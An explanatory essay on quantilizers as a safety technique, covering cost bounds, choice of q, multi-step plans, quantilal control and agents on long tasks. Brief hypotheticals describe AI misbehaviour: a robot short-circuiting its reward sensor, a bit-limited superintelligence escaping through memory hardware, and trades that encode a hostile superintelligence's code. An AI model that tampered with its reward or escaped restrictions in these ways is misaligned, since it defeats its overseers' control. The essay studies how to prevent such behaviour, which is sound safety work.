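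Best-of-n performs better than a quantilizer at equal KL divergence from the base distribution. Best-of-26 has about the same divergence as a 10 percent quantilizer, and it beats a base sample about 96 percent of the time, with an average gain of 1.98 standard deviations. But it can make an output 26 times likelier, so its ceiling on hidden cost is 26 times the base level, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives more score for a given divergence, while rewind-and-repeat gives more for a given amount of computing. For a designer who cares about the worst case, this ceiling matters more than KL divergence, and the quantilizer performs better when the ceilings are equal.

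Two papers seem to disagree about best-of-n, even though both use divergence as the yardstick. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds it essentially optimal, with a win rate within one percentage point of the best possible at any given divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) measures average reward instead, and finds plain best-of-n far from the best tradeoff unless n is large, around 50 in its example. (The soft version also draws n outputs but picks one at random, favouring higher scores.) Both can be right, because a win rate counts only which output ranks higher, while average reward also counts by how much.

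For the same reason, win rates are a poor guide to whether a quantilizer can compete. Shrinking q from 0.1 to one in a million raises the win rate against the base from 95 percent to almost 100 percent, however the scores are distributed. But the same change yielded a little under 50 percent more money in the bell-curve example and 316 times as much in the Pareto example.

### A maximizer that can output only a few bits

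A November 2021 post that LessWrong lists under quantilization treats bits of selection as the length of a message. It argues that a q-quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that must describe its chosen strategy in log₂(1/q) bits. On this view, a 10 percent quantilizer amounts to a superintelligence that can send a message of about 3.3 bits.

Fewer than 2^(n+1) strategies can be described in n bits or fewer. If these strategies make up a fair share of the base distribution, the best of them has a probability of roughly 2^(−n). A quantilizer with a q slightly smaller than that can choose only strategies at least as good.

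The second half uses a pseudorandom generator to produce a fixed list of strategies that resembles a series of random draws from the base. About one in 2^n of these strategies is in the top 2^(−n), so the first such strategy probably appears within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. Stating its position in the list takes about n bits, so an optimizer with slightly more than n bits can specify a strategy as good as the quantilizer's.

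The two agents match only up to a constant number of extra bits, which has to cover the generator and the instructions for using it. The author calls this constant reasonably sized. But if it were 100 bits, the argument would show only that a 10 percent quantilizer does no better than an optimizer with about 103 bits, which could pick out one strategy in 10^31. That bound is too loose to tell us much about q = 0.1. The equivalence is informative only when log₂(1/q) is large compared with the constant.

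The performance at a given q also depends on the base distribution. In reply to a commenter, the author said that a strategy that takes n bits to specify needs to turn up in about one in 2^n random strategies. Random computer programs behave this way if the computer ignores whatever follows the end of a program, because a random string then starts with a given n-bit program once in 2^n tries. Human behaviour doesn't fit this pattern. For example, a person would practically never press the same key a billion times without a break, even though that strategy is very short to describe. The bounded optimizer could choose it, but a quantilizer based on human actions almost certainly would not.

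Another commenter offers a version that works for human actions. Suppose people steering a robot by joystick make coffee about half the time, and developers build a 25 percent quantilizer from a model of their steering. The commenter describes this quantilizer as a human imitator plus a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the imitator's random seed. The superintelligence can only choose among four runs of the imitator, so it can't invent its own way of making coffee.

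Choosing the best of four runs is best-of-4 sampling, which differs from a true 25 percent quantilizer. In the coffee example, each attempt has even odds of success, so all four fail one time in 16, and the imitator with the two-bit helper succeeds about 94 percent of the time. By the p/q rule, a 25 percent quantilizer always succeeds, provided that successful attempts score higher than failed ones.

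Two agents with similar scores can carry different risks, as the commenter who discusses the coffee robot points out. A real superintelligence behind a two-bit channel might find another way out, for instance by manipulating the computer's memory hardware. But a program that samples human actions and sorts them contains no such agent unless the model of human behaviour has somehow produced one. The original poster therefore goes too far in concluding that quantilizers are a failure because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and was not satisfied.

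A quantilizer gets only a few bits of guidance from its score, so the rest of its skill has to come from the base distribution. Nearly all random motor commands would leave the coffee robot twitching on the floor, so selecting from the best tenth of them would barely help. If one random sequence in 2^1000 makes coffee, q has to be about 2^-1000 before the robot makes coffee reliably. If the base distribution is human steering instead, q = 0.5 is enough.

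## How much safety is given up as q shrinks, and how should q be chosen?

If scores follow a bell curve, replacing a 10 percent quantilizer with a 1 percent one adds 0.91 standard deviations to the average score. It also raises the ceiling on expected hidden cost from 10 to 100 times that of the base distribution. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much hidden cost the base distribution has and where in the ranking that cost lies, and designers may not know either.

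### Proving the cost bound

The proof starts from the cap on how likely a quantilizer can make any action:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Multiplying both sides by the action's hidden cost c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{k}{q}$$

where k is the average hidden cost of an action drawn from the base distribution. The proof fails if some hidden costs are negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

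The same argument applies to the probability of a disaster. If every disastrous action has a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. A quantilizer multiplies that probability by at most 1/q, even if the designers don't know which actions are disastrous. As a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* points out, the guarantee holds however badly the designers specified the goal.

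Carey extends the bound to proxy scores that sometimes understate an action's value, provided that they never do so by more than some amount b. Adding b to every hidden cost makes them all non-negative, so the proof works as before, and subtracting b at the end gives a ceiling of

$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

If k and b are both 1, the ceiling for a 10 percent quantilizer rises from 10 to 19.

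### Why no other strategy does better under the same cap

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. The guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of hidden costs, since the designers don't know which actions are harmful. A strategy with the guarantee therefore can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If it did, and that action were the only harmful one, its expected hidden cost would be more than 1/q times the base distribution's.

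A quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any strategy that stays within the cap, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

A penalty for unusual actions doesn't give the same protection as quantilizing if the system then picks a single action. Carey makes this point about algorithms that pick the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human demonstrations. If that action has a base probability of one in a billion, the algorithm makes it a billion times likelier, and the expected hidden cost can rise by the same factor.

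One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers the optimality theorem more important than the idea of staying close to a safe policy, which language model developers already follow when they penalize KL divergence during training. The commenter thinks the theorem matters when designers can easily specify a policy they know to be safe but know nothing about the costs except that they are never negative.

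### What the guarantee depends on

The ceiling gives no protection against a dangerous base distribution, because it is a multiple of that distribution's hidden harm. Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of supposedly honest traders, but one trade in 50 was fraudulent. A 10 percent quantilizer could then commit fraud in one trade out of five, because fraud is profitable and ranks near the top. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expects the statistical tradeoff between safety and filtering to be fairly unimportant compared with the problem of an unsafe training distribution. If that is right, a designer may gain more safety by checking the base distribution than by adjusting q.

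With a sound base distribution, a quantilizer's hidden harm may be far below the ceiling of 1/q times the base's. The actual multiplier is the share of the base's hidden harm that lies above the cutoff, divided by q. A 10 percent quantilizer reaches the full factor of 10 only if all the hidden harm is in the top tenth. If 30 percent of it is there, the multiplier is 3. If hidden harm is unrelated to the ranking, the top tenth contains a tenth of it, and the quantilizer is exactly as safe as imitating the base distribution.

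*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) explains why designers should still plan for the worst case. In its examples, errors in the score occur in exactly the places the agent prefers, as when a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. If the errors occurred at random instead, choosing at random among high-scoring options would achieve nothing.

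The base distribution must also measure how likely an action is, not how many versions of it exist. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent with one action that leads to a good outcome and many that all lead to the same falsely rewarded outcome. Picking randomly among the actions nearly always leads to the false reward, but picking randomly between the two outcomes leads there only half the time. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, whose children earn points for trying new foods and argue about which small changes make an old food new, asked whether a superintelligence could likewise propose thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous action. The reply was that a model of trusted people generates the candidates, and the superintelligence only picks among them.

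### When the score can understate value

Carey compares strategies by the true value each can guarantee when the designers know only that the base's average hidden cost is at most k. He reasons that a good teacher may leave some requirements out of the instructions but must then demonstrate them. The best strategy depends on how wrong the proxy score can be in each direction.

Carey showed that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee if the score can overstate value by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. This result doesn't determine q, and the best choice may be q = 1.

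If the score can understate a plan's value by any amount but overstate it only by a limited amount, a quantilizer is never the best choice. Take the 100 plans with scores from 1 to 100, and suppose that k is 5 and the score overstates a plan's value by at most 30. Imitation guarantees its average score minus k, which is 50.5 − 5 = 45.5. A maximizer guarantees 100 − 30 = 70. The 10 percent quantilizer guarantees only 95.5 − 30 = 65.5, because all ten of its plans could be overstated by the full 30 while unmeasured benefits in other plans keep the base's average hidden cost within k. Its worst-case error is the same as the maximizer's and its average score is lower, so the maximizer always has the better guarantee. If the score could overstate value by up to 60, imitation would have the best guarantee at 45.5, against 40 for the maximizer and 35.5 for the quantilizer.

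If the score can overstate or understate an action's value by any amount, only imitating the base distribution keeps a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. Suppose the base distribution comes from people who choose A and B equally often, and a new strategy chooses A 60 percent of the time. If A does \$1 million of unmeasured harm and B does \$1 million of unmeasured good, people break even on average, while the new strategy loses \$200,000 per decision. Larger unmeasured effects would increase that loss without limit.

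This last case may be the most realistic for a system acting freely, since ordinary actions can have enormous consequences that nobody foresees. Taylor worried about such butterfly effects. A trader's decision to sell a minute earlier might eventually do great good or harm, and a superintelligent system might be able to predict which. Suppose that every ordinary action does \$1 million of unseen good or harm, with equal probability. The base distribution breaks even, but the cost bound counts only the harm, which averages \$500,000. For q = 0.1 the ceiling is \$5 million, which is more than any single action can cost, so the bound is useless. If the ranking happened to put the harmful actions first, the quantilizer would lose \$1 million on every decision, because it would never choose the beneficial actions that offset the harm in the base distribution.

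A narrow task with few side effects is more likely to meet the conditions for quantilizing. The designers must be confident that the score and the demonstrations together cover everything important, and that discarding most of the base distribution's actions won't lose large unmeasured benefits.

### The best q when the average hidden cost is known

Suppose hidden cost is never negative and the designers have a good estimate of k. They can then choose the q that gives the highest guaranteed true value,

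$$G(q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q_q}[U(a)] - \frac{k}{q}$$

Let u(q) be the score at the cutoff. With scores spread smoothly, the average score of the top q is the area under u from 0 to q, divided by q, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{dG}{dq} = \frac{u(q) - G(q)}{q}$$

In the worst case, all the hidden cost is already above the cutoff, so the next actions down the ranking would add none. Including them raises the guaranteed value as long as their score is higher than that value. At the best q the two are equal, which means

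$$k = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[\max(U(a) - u(q),\, 0)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the base distribution's expected excess over the cutoff. This is the average, over the whole distribution, of how far each action's score is above the cutoff, with actions below the cutoff contributing zero.

For normally distributed scores, this average is φ(z) − zq standard deviations, where z is the cutoff. The table applies this formula to the company whose plans earn \$100,000 on average with a standard deviation of \$20,000.

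| q | Hidden cost k for which this q is best | The same in dollars per plan | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 standard deviations | \$8,000 | \$100,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | \$950 | \$125,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.0034 | \$68 | \$146,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.00028 | \$5.50 | \$161,800 |

A 10 percent quantilizer is the right choice if ordinary plans each do about \$950 of unmeasured damage, a little under 1 percent of what they earn. The company can justify a 1 percent quantilizer only if plans from its base distribution do about one-fourteenth as much damage.

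Choosing too small a q is the more expensive mistake. If the company sets q at 0.01 because it believes k is \$68, but k is really \$950, it guarantees about \$58,600 instead of the \$125,600 it would have guaranteed with q at 0.1. Imitating its own people would have guaranteed about \$99,000. If it sets q at 0.1 when k is only \$68, it guarantees \$134,400 instead of \$146,500. A company unsure of k should therefore choose a somewhat larger q than its best estimate suggests.

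Heavy tails favour a much smaller q. If the company's plans follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and the same average, and k is still \$950, the best q is about 0.0004, which guarantees around \$2.6 million. But the company has to be sure the enormous scores are real. If they come from rare, enormous errors, k is much larger than \$950.

In the example with 100 plans, where one disaster causes a loss of 1,000 and so k is 10, the best choice is q = 0.45, with a guaranteed value of 55.8. A 10 percent quantilizer would be best only if the loss were 50. If k were 60, imitation (q = 1) would be the best quantilizer, but its guaranteed value would be −9.5, and the designers would do better not to run the system.

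### A window for pass-or-fail tasks

On a pass-or-fail task, a designer can set separate requirements for success and safety. Let p be the base distribution's success rate and r its rate of catastrophe. The designer wants to succeed with probability at least s and will accept a catastrophe with probability at most e. When q is at least p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q, and its chance of catastrophe is at most r/q. Both requirements hold if

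$$\frac{r}{e} \le q \le \frac{p}{s}$$

Suppose a research task succeeds once in a thousand attempts under the base distribution, and the designer wants a 50 percent chance of success with at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Then q can be at most 0.002. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe once in a billion attempts, q must be at least 0.001, so any q from 0.001 to 0.002 works. If it causes a catastrophe once in 100 million attempts, q must be at least 0.01, and no value meets both requirements.

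| q | Chance of success | Largest chance of catastrophe if r is 1 in a billion | The same if r is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 0.002 | 50% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

With the safer base distribution, a 10 percent quantilizer is a hundred times safer than the designer required, but it succeeds only 1 percent of the time. It is too weak for this task, and the designer can safely use a much smaller q. With the riskier base distribution, it still meets the safety requirement, but a q small enough for this task would be unsafe.

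When the window is empty, the remedy is a better base distribution. Some value of q will work only if the base produces at least s/e successes for every catastrophe, which is 500,000 in this example. If a model succeeded ten times as often at the task, with r still at 1 in 100 million, any q between 0.01 and 0.02 would work.

The designer also has to know r, and testing may not be able to establish it. To be 95 percent confident that r is no more than one in a billion, the designer needs about 3 billion trials without a catastrophe. A 10 percent quantilizer stays within the one-in-a-million limit if r is at most one in 10 million, which takes about 30 million such trials to establish with the same confidence. A larger q is therefore easier to justify with evidence, though even 30 million trials may be too many if each one is a research project.

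### Too large, too small, and the knob between

A quantilizer can fail if q is so large that it lets in too many mediocre actions, or so small that only harmful actions remain. Suppose an online shop has an agent plan its sales promotions. In the base distribution, 90 percent of plans are ordinary and earn 10, while 9.9 percent are good and earn 60. The other 0.1 percent defraud customers, which scores 100 but has a true value of −500.

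| q | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 60.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 64.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 100 | −500 |

At q = 0.5 most of the plans are still ordinary, so both numbers are low. At q = 0.001 every plan is fraudulent. A 10 percent quantilizer does best here because of the numbers chosen for this example. If good plans made up only 0.9 percent of the base distribution, most plans in the top tenth would be mediocre.

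The shop's owners can see only the proxy score, which rises every time they reduce q, so they could easily turn the risk knob described in *Embedded Agency* too far. The survey adds that strong optimization can push a system into a range where the score and the goal are no longer related, so designers may see no sign of trouble while optimization is weak. A good result at q = 0.1 therefore isn't much evidence about q = 0.01. Competition from rival companies adds to the temptation to reduce q. Each small reduction adds only a little risk, and a team may not notice which one was too much until after the damage.

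One alternative is to accept any action whose score is within some percentage of the best score. This avoids filling the selection with mediocre actions, but makes it more likely that the selection contains only harmful ones. In the shop example, only fraudulent plans come within 10 percent of the top score.

Designers can also cap the score at a level that people know they can reach safely. If the shop counts anything above 60 as 60, good and fraudulent plans tie. A 1 percent quantilizer that breaks ties in proportion to the base probabilities then draws from the whole top tenth, and its average true value rises from 4 back to 54.4. The owners can choose such a cap only if they already know what an honest promotion can earn.

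No value of q helps if harmful actions are the only way to get a high score. In that case the designers have chosen a bad proxy and need a new one.

### Setting q from theory

*Embedded Agency* gives the simplest rule, which sets q to the average error of the base distribution divided by the largest average error the designers will accept. If ordinary actions do \$100 of unmeasured damage on average and the limit is \$2,000, q is 0.05. The survey then raises the questions of where the base distribution comes from and how designers would estimate its average error and choose the limit.

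The forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* rejects this rule because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. It instead derives the right amount of optimization from the reliability of the goal, starting with a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data of the same kind as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to test the model on examples held back from training. The designers then look for the distribution over actions with the highest guaranteed value, given that the system's estimate of what people want is at least as accurate as the bound implies. As the estimate improves, the system can optimize harder.

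Such bounds can be very loose. For a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the post cites a theoretical upper bound of about 16 percent error, though the estimated true error is 1.8 percent. A loose bound makes a quantilizer weaker than it needs to be. With normally distributed scores and a true k of 0.0034 standard deviations, the best q is 0.01, but a designer who can only prove an upper bound ten times as high would choose about 0.076. The post acknowledges that its method needs very high certainty about values before it permits much optimization, which would strongly limit capabilities until researchers get much better at teaching values to machines. It also says developers will be tempted to bypass this restriction.

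Everitt and colleagues derive a cutoff from the share of situations in which the reward signal is wrong. Their agent visits every state of its environment, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the researchers assume that high rewards are plentiful, so that at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. If a share ε of all states is corrupt, the cutoff with the best guarantee is

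$$\delta = 1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

and the agent then loses at most 1 − (1 − √ε)² of reward per step compared with the best possible agent. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the cutoff is 0.968 and the loss is at most about 0.06. Agents that maximized reward under similar conditions could lose nearly everything.

In the worst case, this rule keeps a fraction √ε of the states. A 10 percent quantilizer is therefore the right choice when about one state in a hundred is corrupt, and its loss is at most 0.19. This answer depends on having many good states to choose from. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version for environments where the agent can't stay in one place, but they call it impractical because it needs too much data and computing.

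A system that knew exactly how reliable its score was wouldn't need to quantilize. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, works through cases where the agent has the right probability distribution for the errors in its score. The agent's best strategy is then to take the action with the highest expected true value given the action's score. In one case, the errors were normally distributed, but their size varied greatly from action to action. A very high score then mostly indicated a large error, and actions with scores near the middle were better.

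But no real agent has the right distribution, according to the team. An agent that maximizes expected value using slightly wrong beliefs about its errors is still maximizing a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies again. Modelling the errors in those beliefs leads to the same problem, because that model can also be wrong. The team therefore turned to methods that optimize less aggressively, including quantilizers, but had not finished testing them against ordinary maximization when it wrote the report.

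Even a rigorous derivation of q depends on what its author assumes about the errors. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* notes that almost any reasonable way of restraining a system, including the usual penalty on KL divergence, is optimal for some worst-case problem. The commenter considers the important question to be which restraint matches the errors designers want to protect against in practice.

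### Cutting off the very top

If the most extreme actions are the most suspicious, a quantilizer could discard them too. One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth. This band also covers a tenth of the base distribution, so the cap stays at 10, but with normally distributed scores the average gain falls from 1.75 standard deviations to 1.30.

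By Taylor's theorem, a designer who knows only the average hidden cost gets nothing in return for that loss, since the harmful actions could just as well lie in the lower band. Another commenter expects the lower band to contain bad actions too in most cases. Drawing from the 90th to the 99th percentile is worse on both counts. The gain is 1.65 standard deviations, and the narrower band raises the cap to 11.1. Always taking the single action at the 99th percentile would be much worse, because it could make a rare action millions of times more likely.

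Cutting off the top does help when designers have good reason to think the errors are there. In the online shop, discarding the top 0.1 percent and drawing from the rest of the top tenth removes all the fraud and raises the average true value from 54.4 to 60. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* similarly finds, under its own assumptions, that the distribution with the best guarantee leaves out the upper end when the system's estimates of value are too noisy there.

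The shop's owners would still need to know what scores the fraudulent plans get. If those plans scored 55 instead of 100, they would rank just below the good ones, and cutting off the top 0.1 percent would remove only good plans. The AI Safety Camp team found a related problem when errors came from several sources. The expected true value could fall, rise and fall again as the score increased, so a designer who removed only the highest-scoring actions would miss some of the bad ones.

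## What happens when a quantilizer must make many decisions?

The cost bound covers a single draw from the base distribution. An agent that trades shares all day or writes a program makes hundreds of decisions, and its designers can apply q either to each decision or to the whole plan. A 10 percent quantilizer that draws a whole plan makes no plan more than 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If it draws each action separately, the factors multiply, so a plan of n steps can become up to 10^n times as likely.

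### Two games

Taylor's 2015 forum post compares the two methods in two simple games. In each game, the player picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives it as the score. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, so the total score averages 1. The quantilizer has q = 12.5 percent.

If the quantilizer treats the games separately, it draws each number from the top eighth, between 0.875 and 1, and the total averages 1.875. If it treats them jointly, it ranks pairs of numbers by their total and draws from the best eighth of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. The total then averages 1.667.

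Now suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs where both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries. Separate choices produce one every time, so they incur 64 times the base's cost. The joint choice produces one once in eight tries, so it incurs 8 times the base's cost.

The higher score of the separate choices comes from the extra risk. With both methods held to the same ceiling on cost, the joint choice scores better:

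| Method | Average total score | Largest cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | 1 |
| Separate choices, q = 0.354 in each game | 1.646 | 8 |
| Joint choice, q = 0.125 | 1.667 | 8 |
| Separate choices, q = 0.125 in each game | 1.875 | 64 |
| Joint choice, q = 1/64 | 1.882 | 64 |

### A hundred steps

With two games the joint method has only a small advantage, but the gap widens as the steps add up. When the base distribution makes T independent choices and the quantilizer selects separately at each one, the cap on any plan is

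$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_T) \le \frac{D(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{q^{\,T}}$$

A 10 percent quantilizer can make an action up to 10 times more likely at each step, so over 100 separate steps it can make a plan up to 10^100 times more likely. To keep the overall factor at 10, q must be about 0.977 at each step, because 0.977^100 is about 0.1.

The table shows how much this lowers a plan's score, assuming that step scores are normally distributed and a plan's score is their sum. Gains are in standard deviations of a single step's score.

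| Steps | q allowed at each step for an overall factor of 10 | Total gain from selecting at each step | Total gain from a 10 percent choice of whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 7.2 | 55 |

Each method keeps a different tenth of the base distribution's plans. At q = 0.977 the step-by-step agent rejects only the worst 2.3 percent of actions at each step, and about one plan in ten contains no action that bad. Many of those plans have mediocre totals. The agent that chooses whole plans keeps the tenth with the best totals, including some plans with one or two poor steps.

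An agent that ignored the overall ceiling and used q = 0.1 at each of the 100 steps would gain 175 standard deviations, ten times as much as the whole-plan quantilizer. The people it imitates might take any one of its actions on a good day, but they would take a hundred such actions in a row only once in 10^100 attempts. Their safety record is therefore hardly evidence about what such a sequence would lead to.

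According to one answer on the forum page *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, chaining together 100 actions that are each at the 99th percentile differs from picking a policy at the 99th percentile, and the agent soon reaches situations that the base distribution doesn't cover. The answer adds that this may not be all bad, since curing cancer would require leaving ordinary human behaviour anyway, and some moderation at each step might still help in ways nobody understands yet. The cost bound doesn't support the hope that such moderation would help.

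### Why not always choose whole plans?

In Taylor's games, the agent can list complete plans and add up their scores. In most real tasks, the right action depends on what has just happened. A trader, for example, can't decide at nine in the morning what to do at three in the afternoon. The quantilizer therefore has to choose a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation that might arise. With ten decisions and two possible developments after each one, a policy has to cover 1,023 situations.

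To score a policy, the designers must either predict how the world would respond to it or try it out. Ten trials on a real stock market would do ten times the damage of running one ordinary policy, all before the quantilizer had chosen anything, and the market can't be reset between trials. Using records of past human trading avoids this damage, but the best days in the records were partly lucky. For example, an agent that copies the trades of someone who bought shares just before a takeover bid can't make another bid follow.

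In a fully predictable world, the agent can choose its actions one at a time instead of drawing the whole plan in advance. At each step it can weight every action by its base probability and by the chance that the base distribution, continuing from there, would finish in the top q. In Taylor's games the agent would never start with a number below 0.5, because no second number could then bring the total to 1.5. After a first number of 0.6 it would need at least 0.9 from the second, and after 0.9 at least 0.6. Choosing step by step leaves the overall multiplier at 8.

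This method fails when results depend partly on chance. A fund might have a profit target for the year and an even chance of a bad first half. After a good first half, 19 percent of what its human traders might do next would reach the target. After a bad one, only 1 percent would, so the target picks out the top 10 percent of years overall. An agent that always trades so as to reach the target must therefore draw from the top 1 percent in half of all years. If the hidden cost comes from the trades in that top 1 percent, it is 100 times the base level, even though the designers thought they were using q = 0.1.

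### When harm lies in the pattern

Taylor also considers an extra assumption about hidden cost that would make separate choices acceptable. If the total hidden cost is just the sum of a cost for each decision, and each decision presents the same options whatever came before, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_t c_t(a_t)\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_Q[c_t(a_t)] \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_D[c_t(a_t)]$$

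The factor stays at 1/q for any number of steps. For example, if people take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, they do so in about one of every 10,000 tasks of 100 decisions. A 10 percent quantilizer acting separately at each step would do so in at most one task in 1,000, and would also get the full gain of 175 standard deviations.

The assumption fails if harm depends on how the actions combine. In Taylor's example, an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades encode the source code of a hostile superintelligence, the computer will start that superintelligence.

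A coin flipped every minute would spell out a given program of n bits only once in 2^n tries, so this AI, which spells one out through its trades, is astronomically more harmful than the coin. The additive assumption wrongly limits the AI to twice the coin's expected harm, because no single trade is harmful and none is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution.

Taylor points out that separate quantilizing would not produce this sequence, because the choices in different minutes are not coordinated. The example is a problem for the additive assumption because an agent that did coordinate them would count as safe under it. Taylor thought separate quantilizing was probably safe in most cases, but left open whether a weaker assumption could justify it without also implying that the AI that writes the program is safe.

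However, a series of choices can cause harm even if the quantilizer didn't plan it. If selling scores higher than buying, a 50 percent quantilizer that makes each choice separately will sell in every one of the 390 minutes of a New York trading day. The base distribution, which flips a coin each minute, would do that less than once in 10^117 days. If the orders are large enough, the repeated selling could crash the share price, though a single sale would not.

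Even when costs do add up, the bound can fail if today's action changes tomorrow's situation. Suppose a company's managers take out a risky loan on 1 percent of debt-free days and have a 50 percent chance of repaying it on each day they are in debt. They are in debt about 2 percent of the time. A 50 percent quantilizer that scores borrowed money highly takes out a loan on 2 percent of debt-free days and never repays it. The quantilizer at most doubles the probability of any daily decision, but the company eventually ends up permanently in debt. If each day of debt carries the same hidden cost, the long-run average cost is 51 times what it was under the managers.

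### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to agents whose actions affect later situations. Her method, quantilal control, limits how much time the agent spends in each situation relative to the time it would spend there under the base distribution. In the loan example, it would count days in debt directly.

Kosoy uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model with a fixed list of states, a list of actions, and known probabilities for which state follows each state and action. Every state has a known reward and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. Penalties add up over time, and later rewards and penalties count for less. The designers also know the base policy, which is the trusted way of acting, and a limit on its average penalty. If harm depends on the action taken, they have to include the latest action in the state.

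The agent then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value, which is its average reward minus the largest average penalty it might be incurring. Kosoy proves that this amounts to

$$\max_\pi \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)} \right\}$$

Here Z_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with earlier steps weighted more heavily, and Z_σ(s) is the share under the base policy. R is the reward and η is the base policy's average hidden cost. The second term has the same form as k/q in the single-decision guarantee, with 1/q replaced by the largest increase in time spent in any one state. If the agent could distribute its time freely among the states, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer. But the world usually limits which states can follow which, and then no simple rule such as "keep the top tenth" describes the best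 policy.

In the loan example, a debt-free day scores 1 and a day in debt scores 2. Over a long period, permanent borrowing guarantees 2 − 51η per day, while copying the managers guarantees about 1.02 − η. At η = 0.01, borrowing guarantees 1.49 and copying guarantees 1.01, so the agent borrows permanently. At η = 0.05, the values are −0.55 and 0.97, so the agent copies the managers and is in debt only 2 percent of the time.

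Kosoy shows that there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If later rewards shrink by a constant factor per step, the policy can ignore the time too. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, the agent may have to choose its actions at random. In the loan example, a fixed action for each state would leave the company always in debt, never in debt, or in debt every other day, so it couldn't match the managers' 2 percent.

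The computation is manageable for small problems. Kosoy had already found a way to approximate the best policy, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows how to find it exactly with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are the guaranteed value, which the program maximizes, and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The shares must add up to 1 and be consistent with how the world moves between states, and the agent may spend no time in states that the base policy never visits. For every other state, the guaranteed value can't exceed the average reward minus η times the increase in time spent there. Dividing the time spent on each action in a state by the total time in that state gives the policy. When all the inputs are rational numbers, the running time grows only as a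 polynomial in the size of the problem.

That size includes the number of states, which can be too large for any computer to list. A situation described by 300 yes-or-no facts, for example, has about 10^90 possible states. The designers also have to know in advance how the world responds to each action and where the base policy would lead. Kosoy left learning in an unknown environment, working with incomplete observations and handling continuous states for future work. Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agent picks one high-reward state and stays there. They left open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it interacts with its environment.

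Quantilal control doesn't solve Taylor's stock-trading problem unless the state records the entire history of trades. The designers can then apply the penalty to the finished file, and the method gives a valid guarantee. This avoids the unsafe assumption but requires a calculation they can't carry out, because there are 2^1,000,000 possible files.

### Long tasks for AI agents

AI agents now work on tasks long enough for these differences to matter. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated in October 2026 that its agents finished 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in its own research without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

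Independent measurements suggest the same thing but have wide margins of error. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs a tracker called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long a human expert takes on each task and fits a curve relating that time to an agent's success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

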